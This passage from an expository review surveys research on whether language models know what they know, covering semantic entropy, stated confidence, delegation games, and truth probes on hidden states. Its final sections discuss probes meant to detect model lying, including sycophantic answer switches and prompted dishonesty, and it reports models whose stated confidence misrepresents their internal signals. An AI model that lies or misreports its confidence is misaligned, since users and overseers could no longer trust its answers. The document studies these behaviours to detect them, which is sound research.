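In the simplest version, p(c) is the group's share of the samples. Suppose a model is asked ten times where the Belgian botanist was born, and it answers "Ghent" three times, "In Ghent" twice, "Liège" twice, and "In Liège", "Namur" and "Bruges" once each. The shares are 0.5 for Ghent, 0.3 for Liège, and 0.1 each for Namur and Bruges. The four terms of the sum are 0.35, 0.36, 0.23 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 1.17. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers had different meanings and 0 if they all had the same meaning.

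The table compares this with two invented models asked where Curie was born. One learned the correct birthplace, and the other learned from its training text the false claim that she was born in Kraków. Each model words its answer in four ways, using them four, three, two and one times.

| Case | Meanings in ten answers | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist | Ghent 5, Liège 3, Namur 1, Bruges 1 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
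| Curie, correct fact learned | Warsaw 10 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Curie, error learned | Kraków 10 | 1.28 | 0 |

Counting each wording as a separate answer would make the model that learned "Warsaw" look fairly unsure, and grouping answers by meaning corrects this. But a model that keeps wrongly answering "Kraków" gets the same perfect score. Taking a hundred samples instead of ten would not help, because the model would just repeat the error.

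Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They aim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw might have produced a different one. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them. The method can also report a confabulation where there is none. In one of their examples, this happened because some answers gave the exact launch date of a television service and others only the year, and the grouping step treated these as different meanings.

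Arbitrary errors seem to have been common in the models tested, which were from 2023 and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. P(True) averaged 0.698, and a simple classifier modelled on P(IK) and trained on hidden states averaged 0.687. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set, whereas semantic entropy needs no training. P(True) improved with model size, so it may trail semantic entropy by less in current models.

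Farquhar and colleagues' results suggest that the spread of a model's possible answers contains information about its errors. They conclude that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath's results suggested. This seems stronger than the evidence supports, because the method doesn't show that the model uses that spread when deciding whether to answer. A user who sees one answer doesn't see the spread either.

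Rewording a question can reveal instability in a model's answers that repeating it misses. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, expressed facts in five sentence patterns and had small open models choose among candidate answers. Confidence from a single wording was usually too high. The best-calibrated score averaged the model's confidence over all five wordings, counting zero for any wording where it chose a different answer. For Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, this reduced a measure of calibration error similar to ECE from 0.193 to 0.053. Some of the gain may come from lowering scores that were too high. If a model gives "Kraków" under every wording, this score will also be high.

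### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

P(IK) training could in principle get around this problem. Its labels mark which questions the model got wrong, including those on which it always gave the same wrong answer, so the model could learn to recognize such errors. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examined what models actually learn from this training.

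The researchers tested ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without reasoning first. For each question, the researchers defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the right option, and output consistency as 1 − H/ln M, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. The table gives three examples with four options.

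| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Accuracy and consistency agree when a model is confidently right and differ most when it is confidently wrong. In the last row, a confidence score should be near zero if it follows accuracy and high if it follows consistency.

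Before training, the researchers asked each model to state its chance of answering correctly. This stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). They then attached a linear probe to each model's last layer and trained the probe together with small adjustments to the model's weights. On topics held out of training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

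This comparison exaggerates what training achieved, because the first figure comes from the model's stated confidence and the second from a probe on its hidden states. Training a probe without changing the model might have produced some of the improvement. The researchers also gave chat models the question without the usual chat format, which may have made their stated confidence worse.

For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers trained the score on medical questions and tested it on ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases, which the training had left out. The score correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was much too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, the score correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency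 (0.84).

The other models showed the same pattern. Averaged over all ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency on the academic and medical questions, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test used multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training set included harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions. Ophthalmology, by comparison, is further from the other medical topics. Two other results support this explanation. Models trained on arithmetic followed consistency when tested on medical or academic questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the score also tended to match consistency more closely the further a question was from the nearest training questions (a correlation of 0.49).

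On the academic and medical questions, the models first learned to follow consistency, and this carried over to new topics. They later learned how accurate they were on individual training questions, which did not carry over. Yax and colleagues compare this later learning to that of an outside observer who has watched the model's performance on certain topics. Such learning may help explain the weak transfer of P(IK) that Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022, although they did not measure consistency in the same way.

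When the researchers repeated the experiments with a probe in the middle of the network, it still followed consistency more closely than accuracy on medical and academic questions, by about the same margin. This suggests that the first probe's position at the last layer, next to the output probabilities from which consistency is computed, was not the only reason it followed consistency. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On arithmetic, where the first probe had followed accuracy more closely, the difference almost disappeared.

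Following consistency often works, since a capable model is usually right when it is consistent, and a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy would be useful in practice. But it fails on the errors that semantic entropy also misses. In small models compressed to save memory, this kind of training did not find a general signal for such errors. Yax and colleagues suggest that the errors "may not be detectable from the inside", but their experiments don't establish that, because a larger model might have such a signal or a different method might find it.

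## Tests of the confidence that models state in words

Most people who use a language model can't see its probabilities or hidden states, and sampling dozens of answers to every question takes a lot of computation. They can instead ask the model how sure it is. But the model generates its reply as it generates any other text, so the number it gives may not depend on whether its answer is right.

Early results were mixed. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence as a percentage, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that in 2023 Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that the numbers some assistants state can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, which post-training tends to distort. It adds that models were still overconfident when simply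 asked for a number, and that Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found poor calibration across many ways of asking.

### How recent models do

The best recent models do fairly well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions concerned physical scenarios, exact arithmetic or the wording of well-known books, and others concerned facts a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite,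 which scored 0.367.

Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with the volunteer partly because it answered more questions correctly, which the Brier score also rewards. It got 82.7% of its answers right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. Its actual confidences improved on that by 0.040. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time, but the volunteer's actual ratings improved on that by 0.103. By this measure the volunteer's ratings were more informative, though one person can't represent people in general.

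The usefulness of stated confidence also depends on whether the model gives it before or after answering. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the two. On maths questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.500 (chance level) before answering and 0.791 afterwards, when the model had a worked solution to judge. The gains were modest for factual recall, which involves little working.

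Good results on one kind of question may not carry over to another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging an author's age from a text. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or was higher when the model was wrong.

The least favourable evidence comes from an October 2026 study of small models, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg). The study compared stated confidence with two other signals in five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The first signal was the consistency of a model's output over ten answers. The second was a probe's prediction, from the hidden state at the end of the question, of whether those ten answers would disagree. Across all models and question sets, the rank correlation between stated confidence and the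 probe's reading was 0.086, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Stated confidence was also nearly uncorrelated with output consistency, whereas consistency and the probe agreed moderately in most cases. The low correlation shows that the models' stated confidence diverges from the internal signal, but it does not show which is more accurate, because the probe predicted disagreement rather than error.

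The models' stated confidence was inconsistent across formats. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between pairs of formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering had a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. The models gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, yet they passed on 26.8% of those questions.

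On 842 questions with all three signals available, stated confidence still looked well calibrated, with a lower calibration error than output consistency (0.037 against 0.070). But its resolution was only half as high (0.032 against 0.064). Resolution is the term of the Brier score that is higher when confidence sorts answers into groups of different accuracy. After rescaling, the stated confidences stayed close to the models' overall accuracy, much like model B's in the table of ten answers.

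### Games that need no stated confidence

A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can produce a convincing admission of doubt whether or not it has any information about its own accuracy. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore adapted a method from animal research, in which an animal may opt out of trials it finds hard. His Delegate Game has three steps:

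1. The model answers every question in a baseline test, which shows which ones it gets right.
2. In a new conversation, it sees a record of earlier questions and of how often a simulated teammate answered correctly.
3. For each question in the game, it either answers or delegates to the teammate. The goal is to maximize the team's number of right answers.

Suppose the model and the teammate would each get half of the questions right. If the model delegates at random, the team also gets half right. If it delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong, the team gets 75% right, because the teammate answers half of those correctly. The model never has to state its confidence, but it needs some information about its own accuracy for the team to beat 50%.

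Ackerman tested 17 models released between March 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on hard science questions and obscure facts. He measured how strongly a model's decision to answer a question correlated with whether it had answered correctly in the baseline test, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty. Many models did better than chance, and newer ones tended to do better than older ones. But the highest partial correlation was 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the remaining variation in decisions, and few models succeeded on all four question sets.

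This measure may understate what the models can do. Where token probabilities were available, they separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately or poorly, with AUROCs of 0.5 to 0.75. A model that used this weak signal perfectly would still delegate many questions it could have answered. When Ackerman instead compared the decisions with the spread of the baseline probabilities, the correlation reached nearly 0.5.

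Habit also skewed the models' decisions about when to delegate. Some rarely delegated even when the teammate's record was perfect, and OpenAI's models were almost always biased towards answering. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the game, found the opposite bias in Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Ackerman's full study, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's accuracy above the better player's, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

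The main alternative explanation is that models judge the question rather than their own knowledge of the answer. Ackerman controlled for topic, type of answer, question length, the share of non-alphabetic characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. These cues often predicted delegation at least as well as the internal measures did. Models sometimes misused the cues. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at such questions.

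No list of cues can be complete. An unfamiliar name suggests a hard question to anyone, so a model could delegate the question about the Belgian botanist without any information about what its weights contain. Post-training may also have taught models which subjects they are good at. Ackerman replies that models from several developers succeeded on obscure facts that developers are unlikely to have prepared them for. This makes special training an unlikely explanation for all the results, but it doesn't rule out cues that any well-read observer could use. Privileged access would require a model to predict its own errors better than another model can from the same question.

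In a second game, a model is told that its answer in the baseline test was wrong and has to give a different one without seeing the first. To succeed, it must work out what it would have said. Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version in which the prompt described the earlier answer as lost in transmission. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Models might also have changed their answers by choosing at random, picking implausible options or making their choices noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini gave results on both question sets that none of these strategies could explain. Different models did well in the two games, so anticipating an answer seems to be a different ability from judging whether it will be right.

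### A confidence signal stored after the answer

The games suggest that some models can act on an internal confidence signal. Researchers have also looked inside models to find out how they produce a confidence rating. A model might evaluate its answer only when asked for a rating, or it might evaluate the answer while writing it and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

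The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break and then instructions to choose a confidence class. The instructions ended in a colon, after which Gemma named the class. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the wording of a similar prompt, with ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". A hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position, so the one at the line break can't reflect the request for a rating. If changing that state changes the rating, the model must have computed something relevant to its confidence before the request.

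The researchers intervened at the line break, at the final colon and, as a control, at the token just after the line break. They used five methods:

1. **Steering.** They steered along the direction that distinguishes high-confidence from low-confidence answers. At the line break, this raised or lowered the stated confidence most strongly in layers 21–25. At the colon, it worked best in layers 30–35.
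2. **Patching.** They replaced the answer's tokens with an average taken from other questions, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at one position. Restoring the line break recovered part of the confidence, with a peak at layer 25, and restoring the colon recovered nearly all of it in later layers.
3. **Noising.** They left the answer intact but replaced the hidden state at the line break with an average one. This partly disrupted the rating.
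4. **Swapping.** They copied the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence did not produce these shifts.
5. **Blocking attention.** Attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier positions to later ones. With a shorter prompt that requested a digit from 0 to 9, the researchers cut the connection from the line break to the colon, and the stated digit changed in up to 21% of cases. Cutting the colon's direct connections to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control cut.

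Steering, patching, noising and swapping had no comparable effect at the control token. This result and the order of the layers indicate that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the number. The swaps are the strongest evidence, because they moved a level of confidence from one question to another. But most of the effects were partial, so the information probably takes other routes too. With the longer prompt, cutting the connection between the line break and the colon had no effect, possibly because the information passed through the hundred or more tokens between them. The line break also had a special role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in a 24-billion-weight reasoning model.

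Kumaran and colleagues also asked what the stored signal contains. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. They conclude that the model carries out a "sophisticated self-evaluation". The signal contains more than the token probabilities, but Gemma's stated confidence predicted accuracy less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC of 0.71 versus 0.75).

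### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined how the signal behind the stated number relates to accuracy. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model each question 50 times and record the share of right answers.
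2. Train a linear probe to predict that share from the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asks only for a solution.
3. Train another probe to predict the stated confidence from the hidden state at the end of a prompt that asks only for a rating.
4. Compare the two probes' coefficients using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

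In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation on new questions and the stated-confidence probe explained 85%. The cosine similarity between the two probes was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has well-calibrated information about its accuracy but does not use it when it states a number.

Perpendicular coefficients are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are also nearly perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular coefficients can also give similar readings. For example, if two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, one probe could use the first and the other the second. Miao and Ungar checked for shared structure by extracting ten directions for each property, and found the two groups about as far apart as random ones. That makes a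 shared direction less likely, but the readings could still be correlated. When they instead defined each direction as a difference between average hidden states, the similarity rose to 0.26 in one layer.

The similarity fell to −0.63 when a single prompt included requests for both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that a model mistakes the effort of solving a problem for a sign of success. But the request for the rating came first, and the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reasoning itself therefore can't be the cause, although requesting both tasks together does change how the two signals relate.

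Their interventions are more persuasive. Steering along the stated-confidence direction could lower Llama's average rating on maths problems from 45% to 18% or raise it to 86%. They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the stated number towards it. On maths problems, this reduced the calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The hidden states must therefore contain information about accuracy that the models' own numbers don't reflect. But the probe, which was trained on questions with known results, extracted this information, and steering only made the model state the probe's estimate.

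### Components that inflate the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that push its stated confidence up. They worked mainly with two post-trained models of about 3 billion weights, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and proceeded as follows:

1. The model answers a factual question, then rates its confidence in that answer from 0 to 99.
2. For each wrong answer, the researchers write a second version of the conversation with the correct answer in its place. They keep the questions on which this change sharply lowers the model's confidence.
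3. They measure the preference for high ratings as the average raw output score for six high numbers, such as 85 and 90, minus the average for six low ones.
4. They estimate how much each connection inside the model contributes to the difference in this preference between the two versions.
5. They test the most important connections by keeping only those, then by removing them.

The top 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high ratings. The components that mattered were mostly in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

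To test what this circuit responds to, the researchers ran a control experiment on answers such as "architect", which Qwen gave when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. They replaced these answers in four ways and measured the average change in the preference for high ratings.

| Replacement for "architect" | Type | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| politician | correct | −8.50 |
| political leader | correct, worded differently | −8.24 |
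| priest | wrong but plausible | −7.71 |
| board game | wrong and unrelated | −8.68 |

All four replacements lowered the preference by about the same amount. This circuit raises confidence in the answer the model chose, and it doesn't raise confidence in a correct substitute any more than in an absurd one. However, the researchers had selected questions on which the correct answer lowered confidence. On other questions, the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. So although this circuit is insensitive to whether an answer is correct, other parts of the same model may be sensitive to it.

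Zhao and colleagues then steered the ten most important components to reduce overconfidence. On a set of trivia questions, this cut the calibration error from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama and from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen. On academic questions the error fell less, from 0.171 to 0.074 in Llama and from 0.281 to 0.188 in Qwen. They don't report AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so the steering may only have lowered the stated confidence. A standard rescaling of the stated confidence, fitted to labelled answers, reduced Llama's error on the trivia questions to 0.008.

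### Misreported knowledge or a manner of speech

These results could mean that models have information about their accuracy but misreport it, or that the numbers they state mostly reflect how people talk. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues for the second explanation, saying that a model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right".

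Comparisons between a model's stated confidence and its hidden states suggest that models misreport their confidence. Cacioli found that Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and that its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. On the same questions, a probe of its hidden states reached 0.805, and the spread of its first-token probabilities reached 0.701. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found a milder case in a forecasting model, where a probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but no better at ranking its forecasts.

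Cacioli then trained Gemma to state confidence levels based on how often it had answered each question correctly in ten attempts. Its AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, while training on shuffled numbers left it at chance (0.501). A model can therefore learn to put some of this information into words. The result needs replication, because Cacioli's planned version of the experiment failed. That version left out questions the model usually got wrong, so the training data contained almost no examples of low confidence. Even in the successful version, Gemma almost always stated 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points.

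The disagreement between formats in Ghosh and colleagues' study and the fact that Zhao and colleagues' circuit does not track the truth both suggest that a model's stated confidence is a manner of speech. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) provide the clearest evidence for this in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*. They gave Qwen3-4B logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in one of three boxes and only one box has been ruled out, so the model should say only that the pencil "might" be in the blue box. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of such cases when it completed a sentence, in 27% when it could say "I don't know", and in 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

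The researchers identified 20 internal features that push the model towards words like "might", and amplified them in cases where it had been wrongly certain. This corrected 32 of 34 errors when the model completed sentences and 30 of 82 when it could abstain, but only 1 of 241 when it gave numerical ratings, because it gave the top rating a probability of about 95% in these cases. The uncertainty in these puzzles comes from the prompt, so the result may not apply to gaps in what the model learned in training.

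Habit alone can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.791 after solving maths problems, or why moving a hidden state from one question to another moves the confidence level with it. The evidence best fits a combination in which habit largely sets the general level of the numbers, especially in small models, and an internal signal moves them up or down.

That internal signal may track something other than accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models then decided whether to show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In four models that did not reason before answering, including GPT-4o, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65. It predicted the later decision better in all four, by 0.05 to 0.26. Token probabilities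 predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, at 0.62 to 0.80. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence shared with token probabilities, the rest still predicted the decision but was close to chance on correctness. Four reasoning models showed the same split.

On this account, the confidence a model states mainly reflects how likely the model is to keep its answer. This fits the substitution experiment, in which confidence dropped when the answer was not the model's own.

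## Probes that read truth from a model's hidden states

A model's hidden states might contain a signal for truth even where its stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness. Most of the probes described so far predict how well a model will answer a question. A truth probe instead takes a complete statement, usually one a researcher wrote, and predicts whether it is true.

### Fitting a probe to city statements

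Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, worked with 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on each statement and save the hidden state at the final full stop, the only position that can reflect the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers.
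2. Set 478 statements aside for testing. Compute the average hidden state of the other 1,116 and subtract it from every state.
3. Find the direction that best separates the true training statements from the false ones.
4. Score each test statement, using the direction as the linear probe's coefficients. A high score predicts that the statement is true.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed a simple third step, subtracting the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. The table shows an invented example with only two numbers in each hidden state.

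| Statement | Use | Truth | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | training | true | (3, 2) | 5.5 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | training | true | (2, 4) | 4.5 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | training | false | (0, 1) | −4.5 |
| Chicago is in Canada | training | false | (−1, 3) | −5.5 |
| Warsaw is in Poland | test | true | (2, 1) | 1.5 |
| Warsaw is in Spain | test | false | (0, 3) | −2.5 |

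The true training statements average (2.5, 3) and the false ones average (−0.5, 2), so the direction is their difference, (3, 1). All four statements average (1, 2.5). "Warsaw is in Poland" scores (2 − 1) × 3 + (1 − 2.5) × 1 = 1.5, and the probe predicts "true" for any score above zero.

In the real model, the probes separated true from false test statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But a probe that detected only which names often appear together in text, as Paris and France do, would do just as well, so this result alone doesn't show that the probes detect truth.

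### A probe trained without labels

Fitting a probe this way requires someone to label the statements, and people can label only what they can check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using a property of truth: a statement and its negation can't both be true. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true. For probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the probe's loss is

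[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. The second prevents the probe from giving 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. Before training, the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word.

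On ten sets of questions, the probe's accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models. The models' own outputs reached 67.2% after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. This result comes from a single model because the wrong answers did not mislead most of the others.

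The method's weakness is that other properties besides truth also reverse under negation. Most people who accept a statement reject its negation, so a probe for popular opinion could also have a low loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the higher accuracy.

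### Negation, likelihood and transfer

Azaria and Mitchell published another early truth probe in 2023, a small neural network trained on labeled hidden states. It predicted truth better than methods based on the model's output, according to Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both this probe and the unsupervised one and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on statements containing the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that such methods are unlikely to work even if language models have beliefs.

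Marks and Tegmark responded with simpler statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and negated some of them. They also tested whether their probes were detecting likely text instead of true text. For plain city statements, the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85. For negated ones the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of these sets, so likelihood can't account for what the truth probes learned.

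Probes that also work on a new kind of statement give stronger evidence. The researchers trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". Accuracy was above 95% in the models with 13 and 70 billion weights. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares this with the 49% accuracy of a classifier given only the statements' wording. But it also lists much lower accuracy on a test that looks easier. Probes trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" were right 7% of the time in the 13-billion-weight model and 55% of the time in the 70-billion one. The smaller model's probe got nearly everything backwards, presumably because it had learned to check whether the bigger number came first.

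Marks and Tegmark then steered the models along their truth directions and asked whether Spanish translations were true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it did real truths. In the 13-billion-weight model, a direction computed from average states on city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, gave a direction that classified the translations about as well but scored only 0.33 and 0.52. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a direction affects the output. The intervention also isn't very selective, since a direction computed from likely and unlikely text still scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was useless for detecting truth on several datasets.

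Pretraining treats true and false sentences alike, but a model may still develop a truth direction. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible explanation. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, then recognizing which kind of text it is reading helps a model predict what follows. A one-layer model trained on such text first memorized facts and later developed a linear separation of true from false. If real truth directions arise this way, an error repeated on otherwise reliable pages, such as the claim that Curie was born in Kraków, might end up on the "true" side. Marks and Tegmark concede that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" using their uncontroversial statements.

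### Where in the network the probe works

The layer matters more than the early studies suggested. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that the probe that was nearly perfect on city statements had an AUROC of about 0 on their negations. It ranked "The city of Paris is not in France" above "The city of Paris is not in Australia", as it would if it were detecting associated names rather than truth. In the middle layers, the same method produced a probe that did well on both kinds of statement.

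They traced the change by measuring how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the direction that reverses had a share of about 0.38 and the other about 0.1. The shares were equal at layer 12, and after that the direction unaffected by negation dominated. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection therefore applies to this model's early layers but not to its later ones.

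Probes trained on simple statements also do worse on more complex ones, at every depth in the model. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion weights on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained directly on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57. Similarly, probes that worked on arithmetic with one operation did much worse with two or three. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

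Negating the question, rather than the statement, can make a probe perform worse late in the network. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models "Is the proposed answer correct?" and fitted a probe to the last layer. Its AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650 when the question ended in "incorrect" instead. Halfway through the network, AUROC was almost the same for both questions (0.786 and 0.783).

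To repair the probe, the researchers compared hidden states for the same answer under different instructions, so the differences came from the instructions. These differences were concentrated in a few directions, typically eight. Removing those directions from the probe raised its AUROC on the "incorrect" question to 0.802, close to the 0.805 of a probe fitted to that question. The repair needs no labels, although the original probe does.

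Jang and colleagues also looked at cases in which a model's replies to the ordinary and negated questions contradicted each other. They fitted a probe to the replies to the ordinary question. After the repair, the probe could still predict those replies from the hidden states under the negated question, with an AUROC of 0.953. So a model that contradicts itself when a question is reworded may have kept the same judgement and failed to express it.

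### Many truths or one

Ying and colleagues tested whether truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B transfer across five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the others. They failed on two sets that involve lying, where their AUROC was about 0.55.

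For the first set, the researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a biography of a user who had relevant expertise and believed a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie, which assumes that the model believed its first answer. But some models might have switched because an expert's opinion is evidence.

The second set begins with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Since the user now expects falsehoods, true statements count as lies. A probe that tracked only truth would rank this set backwards, with an AUROC near 0. A score close to chance means the probes tracked neither truth nor the user's expectation. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on this set and tested it on the five ordinary kinds of truth, its AUROC was about 0.28.

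A single probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them, so poor transfer doesn't prove that a model has no general truth direction. A probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up both general signals and signals specific to that kind, and the specific ones cause errors on other kinds. However, the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie it succeeded on, and nobody can supply examples of a kind they haven't thought of.

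The researchers could also predict which probes would transfer. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' coefficients explained 56% of the variation in transfer. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the hidden states vary explained 98%. This weighted version is the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data, which makes the 98% less surprising. The result still supports the doubt raised in the previous section about Miao and Ungar's perpendicular probes.

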